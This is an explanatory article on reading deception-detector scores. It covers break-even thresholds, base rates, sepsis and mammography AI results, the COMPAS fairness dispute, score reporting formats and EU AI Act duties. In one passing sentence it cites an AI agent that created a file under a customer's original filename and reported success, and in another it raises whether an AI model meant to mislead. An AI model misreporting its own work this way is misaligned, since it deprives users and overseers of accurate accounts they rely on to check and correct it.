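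Helm's results suggest that which mistake people make could depend on the wording. "A 14 percent chance that she lied" may lead a manager to think the employee might be a liar, while "an 86 percent chance that she told the truth" may lead a manager to think she is honest. If so, two managers could form opposite impressions from the same result, even though both could repeat the number correctly. A count, such as 80 lies among 575 flagged statements, at least shows both the lies and the true statements. But a manager can't judge from the count alone whether 14 percent justifies acting, because that also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

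## When is a 14 percent risk high enough to act on?

Whether a manager should act on a 14 percent chance that a flagged statement is a lie depends on the harm of acting mistakenly and the harm of doing nothing. Checking a receipt makes sense at a much lower probability than dismissing someone, because dismissing an honest person does far more harm than wasting a few minutes on a check. Acting also makes sense at a lower probability when the suspected lie would hide a large fraud rather than a padded taxi fare. If the score is calibrated, a short formula can combine these considerations.

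### The break-even probability

Call the probability of a lie *q*, the cost of a false alarm *F* and the cost of a miss *M*. *F* is how much worse it is to act against an honest person than to leave her alone, and *M* is how much worse it is to leave a liar alone than to act. If the manager acts, she makes a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *F*. If she does nothing, the expected cost is *q* × *M*. Acting is better when

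q × M > (1 − q) × F

which rearranges to

q > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, she should act when the probability of deception is above 50 percent. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. Acting at 14 percent makes sense only if a miss is at least 86/14, or about six, times as bad as a false alarm, because among 100 statements with that score she would act on 86 honest ones to catch 14 lies.

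Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for computer classifiers and notes that the costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. It can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of the amount.

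For a $1,000 payment, a false alarm therefore costs $40 (the $20 plus $20 in lost earnings) and a miss costs $1,020, so the bank should refuse the payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8 percent. For a $100 payment, the costs are $22 and $120, and the threshold is 15.5 percent. At 14 percent, the bank should refuse the $1,000 payment and approve the $100 one.

Doctors can use the same formula to find out how a patient weighs two harms. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), Vickers, Cronin and colleagues describe a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20 percent. That threshold means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They suggest that most men's thresholds would fall between 10 and 40 percent, since few would wait for a 50 percent risk.

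To judge whether a test is worth using at a given threshold *t*, Vickers and colleagues calculate its net benefit, which subtracts the false alarms from the correct flags after weighting them by the odds at the threshold:

net benefit = (correct flags − false flags × t / (1 − t)) / number of cases

In the office, the example detector makes 80 correct flags and 495 false ones. If the threshold for acting is 5 percent, acting on every flag is as good as catching 54 lies with no false alarms. At a threshold of 50 percent, it is as bad as raising 415 false alarms and catching no lies. Acting on every flag breaks even at a threshold of 13.9 percent, which is the detector's precision.

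A statement the detector doesn't flag still has about a 1 in 470 chance of being a lie, so a manager who thinks a miss is more than 470 times as bad as a false alarm should act on every statement, flagged or not. The detector's result can change her decision only if she thinks a miss is between about 6 and 470 times as bad.

### A second look, a refused visa and a conviction

The costs in this table are illustrative, but they show how far apart reasonable thresholds can be.

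| Response | Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Threshold | At 14 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-minute check that saves ten hours if it finds a lie | 59 | 1.7% | Act |
| A refused visa, if both mistakes are equally bad | 1 | 50% | Don't act |
| A criminal conviction, if a wrongful one is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal | 0.1 | 91% | Don't act |

The threshold is above zero because checking takes time. If it took none, the manager should check everything. At ten minutes each, the office's 575 flags would take 96 hours to check and could reveal 80 lies, or one for every 72 minutes of work. That is worthwhile if finding a lie saves more than 72 minutes of work is worth, as finding a false expense claim of any significant size easily would.

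Refusing a visa is much harder to justify at 14 percent, because the border service would turn away about six honest travellers for every liar. An official might defend this if the suspected lie concealed a planned attack, but could hardly do so if a student had overstated her savings. A false alarm also harms the traveller rather than the official. The traveller may miss a wedding or lose a job offer, so an official who thinks only of her own record will set the threshold too low.

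The figure for a conviction comes from William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If he meant that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent. To reach it from the office's base rate of 1 in 100, a prosecutor would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 990. One flag from the example detector has a likelihood ratio of 16, and two independent flags have a combined ratio of 256.

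### Sepsis alerts: 12 percent precision and little benefit

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals try to catch it early because delay can kill. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model produced alerts for 6,971 stays, of which 843, or 12 percent, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent of the total.

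A precision of 12 percent would justify a nurse's bedside check if missing sepsis were at least seven times as bad as an unnecessary check, and it is surely much worse than that. The low precision alone therefore doesn't condemn the model, but its alerts added little. An average patient already had a 7 percent chance of sepsis, and an alert raised this only to 12 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Doctors were also treating most of the detected cases in time without the model's help. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 alerts. Staff who answer that many alerts for one useful warning may start to ignore them and miss the cases the model does catch.

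A US government summary made the result look better than it was. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* describes the model as "63% effective at detecting sepsis early". That figure is the model's AUROC of 0.63, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases. Epic had reported a higher AUROC, but in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that the company's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

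Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to its own past patients. With thresholds set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 7 to 14 percent of the old version's. That threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient who scored 20 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

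Two other studies of the second version found a precision closer to the 2021 figure.

| Test | Share of sepsis caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, published 2021 | 33% | 12% |
| Second version, four health systems | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Second version, Tufts Medicine, not tuned locally | 62% | 14.5% |
| Second version, Mass General Brigham | 82% | 11% |

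The Mass General Brigham figures come from Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. At Mass General Brigham, the later version had slightly lower precision than the first version had in Michigan, but it caught 82 percent of sepsis cases instead of 33 percent, and sepsis was less than half as common. The two tests used different definitions of sepsis, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a hospital that looked only at precision would see no improvement.

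Precision also depends on what the researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a study at Tufts, reports a precision of 14.5 percent when each hospital stay is counted once, or about six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers judged predictions hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, precision was only 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after one fires. In a simulation, this made the model barely better than chance, probably because an early false alert silenced the later, correct one.

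Wong and colleagues recommend bedside screening by nurses or a team discussion to separate real cases from false alarms. Their study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Mammography: most recalls are false alarms, and screening still works

Breast cancer screening also produces mostly false alarms, but it has a good way of resolving them. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists read half the mammograms with help from AI, and pairs of radiologists read the other half without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Both methods recalled about 1.5 percent of women who didn't have cancer. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancer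 between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76), though that difference could be due to chance.

These conditions are close to those in the office. About 8 in 1,000 women had cancer, a base rate of just under 1 percent, and the hit rate was 80 percent. But the false alarm rate was much lower than the example detector's 5 percent, so precision was higher. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the trial, found 338 cancers among the 1,110 women recalled in the AI group, or 30 percent. The other 772 women went through a worrying recall but did not have cancer.

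Radiologists, not the AI, decided which women to recall. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The researchers told the radiologists to recall women in the highest-scoring 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Doctors then confirmed each cancer by examining tissue from a biopsy or an operation.

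German figures show that follow-up tests can make a flag worth acting on even when its precision is close to 14 percent. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women screened with and without AI support in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

| Stage | Women | Share who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 461,818 | 0.6% |
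| Recalled for more tests | 19,330 | 14.9% |
| Sent for a biopsy | 4,824 | 59.6% |

The 14.9 percent risk only had to be high enough to justify more imaging, such as ultrasound or an MRI scan, because doctors did not treat any woman for cancer on the basis of a mammogram alone. The extra imaging spared about 14,500 of the recalled women a biopsy, and biopsies settled most of the remaining doubt. False alarms still caused anxiety, and about 1,900 women had a biopsy that found no cancer.

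### What is the follow-up test for a suspected lie?

A good follow-up test lowers the threshold for a first flag, because an honest person flagged by mistake then faces a check instead of an accusation. Suppose the office can compare flagged statements with a reliable record that contradicts 95 percent of lies and 1 percent of honest statements, and that the record's errors are unrelated to the detector's. Of the 575 flagged statements, the record would contradict 76 lies and about 5 honest statements. The manager would then be 94 percent sure that a contradicted statement was a lie, and would have reason to begin a formal inquiry.

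Whether such a record exists depends on what the lie is about. A receipt, a visitor log or a call to the client can test a claim about where an employee spent Tuesday. The AI agent that created a file under a customer's original filename and reported success left a log of what it did. These checks resemble a biopsy because they examine the disputed fact itself instead of signs that someone might be lying about it.

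Many of the lies that interest governments have no such record. A traveller's plans exist only in her head until she carries them out, and no document can prove an employee's loyalty. Nor is there a record of whether an AI model meant to mislead or had merely picked up a habit in training. A second lie detector is a poor substitute for a biopsy because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Harder questioning isn't much better, because an honest person can only repeat the denial.

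Without a follow-up test, a flag can stay unresolved, as it did for the CIA officers whose careers stalled for years after inconclusive polygraphs. The harm from that suspicion counts toward *F* and raises the threshold. Before screening anybody, an agency that plans to "look into" its flags should decide what evidence would clear someone. If it can't name any, a flag amounts to an accusation, and a 14 percent probability is far too low to justify most accusations.

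### COMPAS and the two meanings of a fair score

The calculations so far have treated everyone as part of one population. When base rates differ between groups, the same threshold can distribute false alarms unequally, and a dispute about American court software showed that no adjustment removes the problem entirely. The software, Northpointe's COMPAS, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that they were biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk, and among those who did reoffend, they were about half as likely to have been rated low risk.

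Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating had the same precision for both groups, meaning it was equally reliable. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, showed that the scores were calibrated for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that ProPublica and its critics were both right about the numbers, and that the unequal error rates followed from the equal precision.

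The reason is an identity that links four of this subject's basic quantities:

false alarm rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × hit rate

If precision and hit rate are the same in two groups, the group with the higher base rate must also have the higher false alarm rate. The base rate and hit rate determine the number of correct flags, and the precision determines how many false flags come with each correct one. Dividing the false flags by the number of honest people gives the false alarm rate. In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had reoffended within two years, according to the records.

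Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups take a lie detector test, and 1 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B are lying. The table shows two ways of treating group B.

| | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 | 491 of 9,900 (5%) | 14% |
| Group B, same precision as A | 160 of 200 | 983 of 9,800 (10%) | 14% |
| Group B, same false alarm rate as A | 160 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 (5%) | 25% |

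With equal precision, an honest member of group B is twice as likely to be flagged as an honest member of group A. With equal false alarm rates, a flag is much weaker evidence against a member of group A than against a member of group B. Precision and false alarm rates can both be equal only if the base rates are equal, the detector never flags an honest person, or the hit rates differ. Letting the hit rates differ can mean missing many true cases in one group. Chouldechova calculates that giving Black defendants the same false alarm rate and precision as white defendants would mean missing about 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

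ProPublica's argument focuses on people who did nothing wrong. An honest member of group B has no control over how often others in the group lie, yet she faces twice the risk of a false accusation. Chouldechova shows that when a flag brings a penalty, this difference in risk leads to unequal punishment. If every flagged person receives a 20-day suspension, honest people lose an average of one day in group A and two in group B. In Broward County, differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

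Northpointe's side argues that if 14 percent meant a 10 percent risk in one group and a 20 percent risk in the other, an official would have to look up a person's group to interpret the score. The formula for when to act partly supports this view. If the scores are calibrated in both groups and each kind of mistake does equal harm in both groups, the formula gives one threshold for everyone. Using two thresholds would then mean acting against one person while leaving alone another who is just as likely to be lying.

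But those conditions may not hold. COMPAS's developers could count only the crimes that came to light, and Chouldechova notes that US police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates are wrong, and a score that looks calibrated may not be. A border service has the same problem if it searches travellers from one country more thoroughly and so catches more of their lies.

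Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and suggests that accepting unequal precision in return for equal error rates may sometimes be better. The case for this trade is strongest when a flag leads directly to a penalty. When a flag leads to help, such as a place on a treatment programme, a higher false alarm rate may benefit a group. When a flag leads to a quick check that reliably clears honest people, false alarm rates remain unequal but the difference does much less harm.

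### Can anyone put a price on a false accusation?

Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad it is to harm an honest person's reputation compared with failing to prevent an attack, whether or not the person who chose it did the calculation. Many people object to this approach because it seems to require such a judgment, but that objection applies to every threshold. Taken at face value, PolyScore's rule of labelling people deceptive only above 95 percent implies that a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a miss.

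The National Research Council's example of ten spies among 10,000 employees can be read the same way. Moving from the threshold that catches most spies to the one that limits false alarms spares 1,559 loyal employees from failing the test but lets six more spies pass. An agency that prefers the second threshold is treating a missed spy as less than about 260 times as bad as a false alarm. Its officials may never have considered that number, and it might alarm some of them.

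Stating how much worse one mistake is than the other lets people challenge that judgment. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify someone who will reoffend is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk. A ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of 28 percent, and a ratio of 15 gives about 6 percent, so a court would act on a 14 percent risk under the second ratio but not the first. Both estimates treat a miss as the worse mistake, whereas Blackstone thought a wrongful conviction was ten times as bad as letting a guilty person go. A defendant's lawyer could reasonably ask why the order should change when the court is predicting a crime instead of punishing one.

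A manager can use the rule without knowing the exact ratio. She should act at 14 percent if every ratio she finds plausible is above six, and she shouldn't if every one is below six. If her range includes six, she needs to estimate the ratio more carefully or look for better evidence.

A more serious objection is that some acts are wrong however many liars they would catch. Someone who believes this about punishing people based on a score won't be persuaded by a better estimate of *F*. The argument about implied prices doesn't refute her either, because she can rule the punishment out. The office would then have to choose among milder responses, such as checking a receipt or asking for a document, and it would still need a threshold for each.

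## How should a deception score be reported?

A manager who has chosen a threshold for acting must still read the score correctly, which depends partly on how the developer presents it. The developer of the example detector could describe the same flag in several ways.

| Format | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 14 percent chance of a lie |
| Counts | 80 of the 575 flagged statements are lies |
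| Words | Low probability of deception |
| Interval | 11 to 17 percent chance of a lie |
| Likelihood ratio | A lie is 16 times as likely as an honest statement to produce this result |

### Counts

Psychologists have tested counts more than any other format. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that judging how well people reason about probabilities requires considering the format of the numbers. One of their problems was a version of the mammogram question that most of Eddy's physicians got wrong. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Another 95 women test positive without having cancer. To find the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer, a reader only has to divide 8 by 103, instead of working through Bayes' theorem with percentages. According to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve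 Bayesian Reasoning*, 48 percent of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants answered such problems correctly with counts and 22 percent with probabilities.

Professionals also benefit from counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students got 7 percent of answers right with probabilities and 45 percent with counts. On the easiest task, they got 1 percent right with probabilities and 59 percent with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians given counts were right 46 percent of the time.

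Pooled results are less impressive. McDowell and Jacobs combined 20 years of such experiments in a 2017 meta-analysis. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that the meta-analysis found success rates of 24 percent with counts and 4 percent with probabilities, so most people got the answer wrong even with counts.

Weber and colleagues found that many of those people had converted the counts back into probabilities. In the office example, such a reader would turn 80 out of 100 lies into 80 percent and 495 out of 9,900 honest statements into 5 percent, and would then need Bayes' theorem to combine the percentages. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, the habit of sticking to a familiar method when an easier one is available.

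Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation, that people learned from counting cases long before anyone invented percentages. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* examines two simpler explanations, that counts require fewer mental steps and that they match the form of the question. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* points out that natural frequencies make it easy to see which group is part of which.

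Reporting results as counts can still leave out the base rate. A developer might advertise that the detector flags "80 in 100 lies and only 5 in 100 honest statements". These counts aren't natural frequencies, because the developer has scaled both groups to 100 and so removed the base rate. A reader would probably conclude that 80 out of 85 flags are right.

Training can raise the success rate well above 24 percent. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes 160 gynaecologists who were given probabilities and asked to choose which of four answers explained what a positive mammogram meant. At first 21 percent chose correctly, when guessing would have produced about 25 percent. After they learned to translate the probabilities into counts, 87 percent did. Intelligence analysts also gave more coherent estimates after brief instruction with trees of counts, according to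 *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, although coherent estimates can still be wrong.

A manager shouldn't need this training, because the developer can do the calculation for her and report that "80 of the 575 flagged statements are lies." More than 24 percent of managers would presumably understand that sentence, but the experiments don't show that those who understood it would act sensibly. Helm's participants remembered how rare false allegations were, yet their judgments of the case still depended on whether the statistic mentioned true allegations or false ones.

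### Pictures

An icon array is a grid of small figures, one for each case, with some in a different colour. For the office's flags, it could have 575 figures, 80 of them red. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* reports that grids like this are most helpful to patients who are bad with numbers. Results for pictures in general are mixed, and it matters a great deal whether they come with counts or probabilities. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* describes an experiment with problems that included tree diagrams and tables. When the problems used counts, 42 percent of answers were right, significantly more than when they used probabilities.

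A grid showing only flagged statements makes the risk look small, because only 14 of the 100 figures are red. It would be better to show two grids, one of 100 ordinary statements from the office with 1 red figure and one of 100 flagged statements with 14. A manager could then see that flagged statements are more likely to be deceptive, but that most flagged employees are honest.

### Words

A label such as "low" or "unlikely" is quick to read, but people disagree widely about what it means. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

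Some organisations have since published official definitions, but these don't agree with each other either.

| Scale | Term for 14 percent | What the term covers |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence reports | Very unlikely | 5 to 20% |
| UN climate panel | Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Side effects listed with EU medicines | Very common | 10% or more |

Each scale makes sense for its own subject. A side effect that harms one patient in seven is very common compared with other side effects, and a flagged statement with a one-in-seven chance of being a lie is high risk compared with the average statement in an office where 1 in 100 is a lie. A user who sees only the word on a screen can't tell which comparison the developer had in mind.

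David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the climate panel's reports and found that they read the probability terms as less extreme than the panel intended, even when they could consult the definitions. Printing the numerical range beside each term worked better. If a developer has to print the number anyway, adding a word helps little and may mislead readers.

### Intervals and confidence

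An interval shows how precise a figure is. If auditors checked all 575 flags and found 80 lies, the 95 percent interval around 14 percent would run from 11 to 17 percent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that numerical ranges lowered people's trust in a figure only slightly, while vague statements that the figure was uncertain lowered it more.

Readers may mistake a narrow interval for a guarantee. The range from 11 to 17 percent accounts only for chance variation among the office's own flags. Precision would be 7 percent in a branch where 1 statement in 200 is a lie and 25 percent in one where 1 in 50 is a lie, both well outside the interval.

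Showing users a model's confidence has had modest benefits in experiments. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy of IBM (2020) asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People who saw the model's confidence sensibly relied on the model more when its confidence was high, but their final predictions were no more accurate. To do better than the model, a person needs information the model lacks. In lie detection, Loconte and colleagues even found that people's judgments moved further from an AI's accusation when the AI was more confident in it.

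Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right, and that longer explanations increased their confidence without any gain in accuracy. A chatbot that writes "14 percent" followed by three paragraphs of reasons may therefore seem more reliable than one that writes only the number, even though readers can't tell from the reasons whether the number is calibrated.

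### Reporting only the likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists instead leave the base rate out on purpose. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends that an expert report how much more likely the findings are if the prosecution's account is true than if the defence's is. The expert doesn't estimate the chance that the defendant is guilty, because that also depends on the alibi, the witnesses and everything else the court has heard.

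For the office, the report would state that a lie is 16 times as likely as an honest statement to be flagged. Unlike "14 percent", this ratio contains no hidden base rate, so managers in a fraud unit and in the office can both start from it if the detector's error rates are the same in both places. The ratio also makes it easier to add further evidence without counting anything twice.

Where possible, the developer should give the ratio for the particular score. In the earlier example of 75 high-scoring flags and 500 weaker ones, the ratios are about 149 and 7, so the average of 16 describes neither group well.

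One objection is that ordinary readers will take the ratio for a probability. They could easily read "a lie is 16 times as likely as the truth to produce this result" as "this is 16 times as likely to be a lie as the truth", which would mean a 94 percent chance of deception. Verbal labels can be misread too. The European network's scale calls a ratio of 16 "moderate support", and in experiments by Kristy Martire and colleagues, some people treated weak support for guilt as evidence of innocence.

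Supporters of the ratio can reply that people misread percentages too, and that an expert who states a probability of guilt has to invent a base rate, which she should not be choosing. They can also explain the ratio with counts, as in the earlier example of the 100 townspeople with the culprit's blood type. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that using counts helps judges and lawyers understand a DNA match.

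The reply works better in court than at a border. A jury spends days hearing other evidence, while a border guard may have a minute and no evidence except the flag. If the developer leaves the base rate to the guard, he will probably ignore it. The ratio also depends on data that someone chose. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal rejected a ratio for a shoe print because its underlying figures were too unreliable, and ratios based on volunteers' lies about their weekends deserve similar suspicion. A lie detector's report should therefore include the ratio, a probability, and the base rate used to calculate that probability.

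### When nobody knows the base rate

Often there is no good estimate of how common lying is. In that case, the developer can show the result for several plausible rates, as in the earlier table of precision by base rate, so the manager can see how much the result depends on the assumed rate.

She can also work backwards from the decision. Dividing the odds at her threshold by the likelihood ratio gives the lowest base rate at which a flag would justify acting:

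lowest base-rate odds = threshold odds / likelihood ratio

| Response to a flag | Threshold | Lies must be at least this common |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-minute check | 1.7% | About 1 in 945 |
| A refused visa | 50% | 1 in 17 |
| A criminal conviction | 91% | 5 in 13 |

Someone who doesn't know whether 1 statement in 50 or 1 in 500 is a lie can still order the ten-minute check, because it is worthwhile at either rate. She can't justify a refusal in either case. More research into the base rate would be useful only if her range included the figure in the last column.

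A list of possible rates lets a manager who already distrusts an employee pick the highest one. An office can prevent this by requiring the manager to write down an assumed rate, and the reason for it, before seeing the result.

### A model report

A full report for the example detector might look like this. The audit in it is hypothetical.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Result | Flagged for checking |
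| What the number means | About 14 in 100 statements that the detector flags in this office are lies (95 percent interval: 11 to 17). This is an average over all flags and ignores any other evidence about the employee. |
| What counts as a lie | A factual claim that auditors judged knowingly false |
| Population assumed | Written expense and attendance statements by this office's staff, of which about 1 in 100 are lies |
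| Counts | Out of 10,000 statements, the detector flags 80 lies and 495 honest statements. It misses about 20 lies. |
| Other base rates | If 1 statement in 1,000 is a lie, about 2 in 100 flags are right. At 1 in 200 it is 7, at 1 in 20 it is 46, and at 1 in 10 it is 64. |
| Strength of the evidence | A lie is 16 times as likely as an honest statement to get a flag |
| Last checked | March to May 2026, on 10,000 statements from this office. Auditors compared all 575 flagged statements and a random 2,000 of the rest with the same kinds of record. |
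| Not checked on | Contractors, spoken interviews, statements in other languages |
| Suitable use | Comparing the statement with a receipt or visitor log |
| Unsuitable uses | Discipline, dismissal, refusing a claim, or recording that the employee lied |

The number of missed lies is the least certain entry. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged statements would contain only about four lies, and a count that small is consistent with anywhere from 5 to nearly 50 missed lies in total, so the hit rate could be as low as 62 percent or as high as 94 percent. The 14 percent figure is more certain because the auditors checked every flag. But it describes flags as a group, and testing whether individual scores of 14 percent are calibrated would take the much larger sample described earlier.

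A border guard can't read eleven entries for each traveller. Most entries are the same for every flag, so they could go in a manual, and the screen could show two sentences: "About 14 in 100 travellers flagged like this one are lying. Check the documents before taking any other action."

If a screen shows only "14 percent", the manager can't tell what kind of number it is or which base rate it assumes. Depending on the base rate, the same 14 percent could mean the employee is 14 times as likely as average to be lying, or less likely than average.

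Calling the detector "95 percent accurate" is worse, although it is true. Most people would take it to mean that a flag is 95 percent likely to be right, when 86 percent of flags are wrong. Nearly all of the correct results are honest statements that the detector passed, but the manager is looking at a flag. A salesman could even claim 95 percent accuracy for the laboratory test, where overall accuracy was 87.5 percent, by quoting the share of honest statements that the detector passed.

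### What EU law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its Annex III, reproduced in SpringLex (2024), lists "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when used in policing or by public authorities that deal with migration, asylum and border control. A system like iBorderCtrl would fall under the second of these uses.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) explain what "similar tools" means in policing. The term covers voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain imaging and programs that interpret micro-expressions, body language or speech cues. It does not cover software that transcribes an interview and marks changes in tone, as long as the software draws no conclusion about truthfulness. A program that judges a witness's credibility by comparing her statements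 with each other and with verified facts falls under a separate high-risk entry, on the reliability of evidence.

The draft also states that a high-risk label doesn't make a tool lawful, since other EU or national laws may forbid it. The Act doesn't cover systems that intelligence agencies use exclusively for national security, so an EU country's equivalent of the Pentagon's vetting programme could be exempt from these duties.

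Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" that stays consistent throughout their life. The Act sets no minimum, and Recital 74 ties the level to the system's intended purpose. Under Article 15.3, developers must declare in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used. Article 13 requires those instructions to be complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to the organisations that use the system, and to state its intended purpose and limitations.

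None of these provisions mentions precision or the base rate. A developer could declare an overall accuracy of 95 percent, describe the test honestly and argue that it had met the duty to state a metric. The best counterargument is that another part of Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A police officer can't interpret a flag without some idea of how often flags are wrong. The developer may not know how common lying is among the people each police force tests, but it could supply the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the results at several base rates.

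Regulators have not yet settled how much detail is enough. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that it is hard to write useful general criteria for such varied systems, and proposes defining the main categories of information that developers must provide. Technical standards were meant to fill in the details, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

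Those delays are one reason the duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. The exemption also covers new units of an existing model, so a police force could buy an unchanged lie detector in 2029 without the declared accuracy figures that a new product would need. The exemption ends on August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, including the polygraph-like tools of police and border services.
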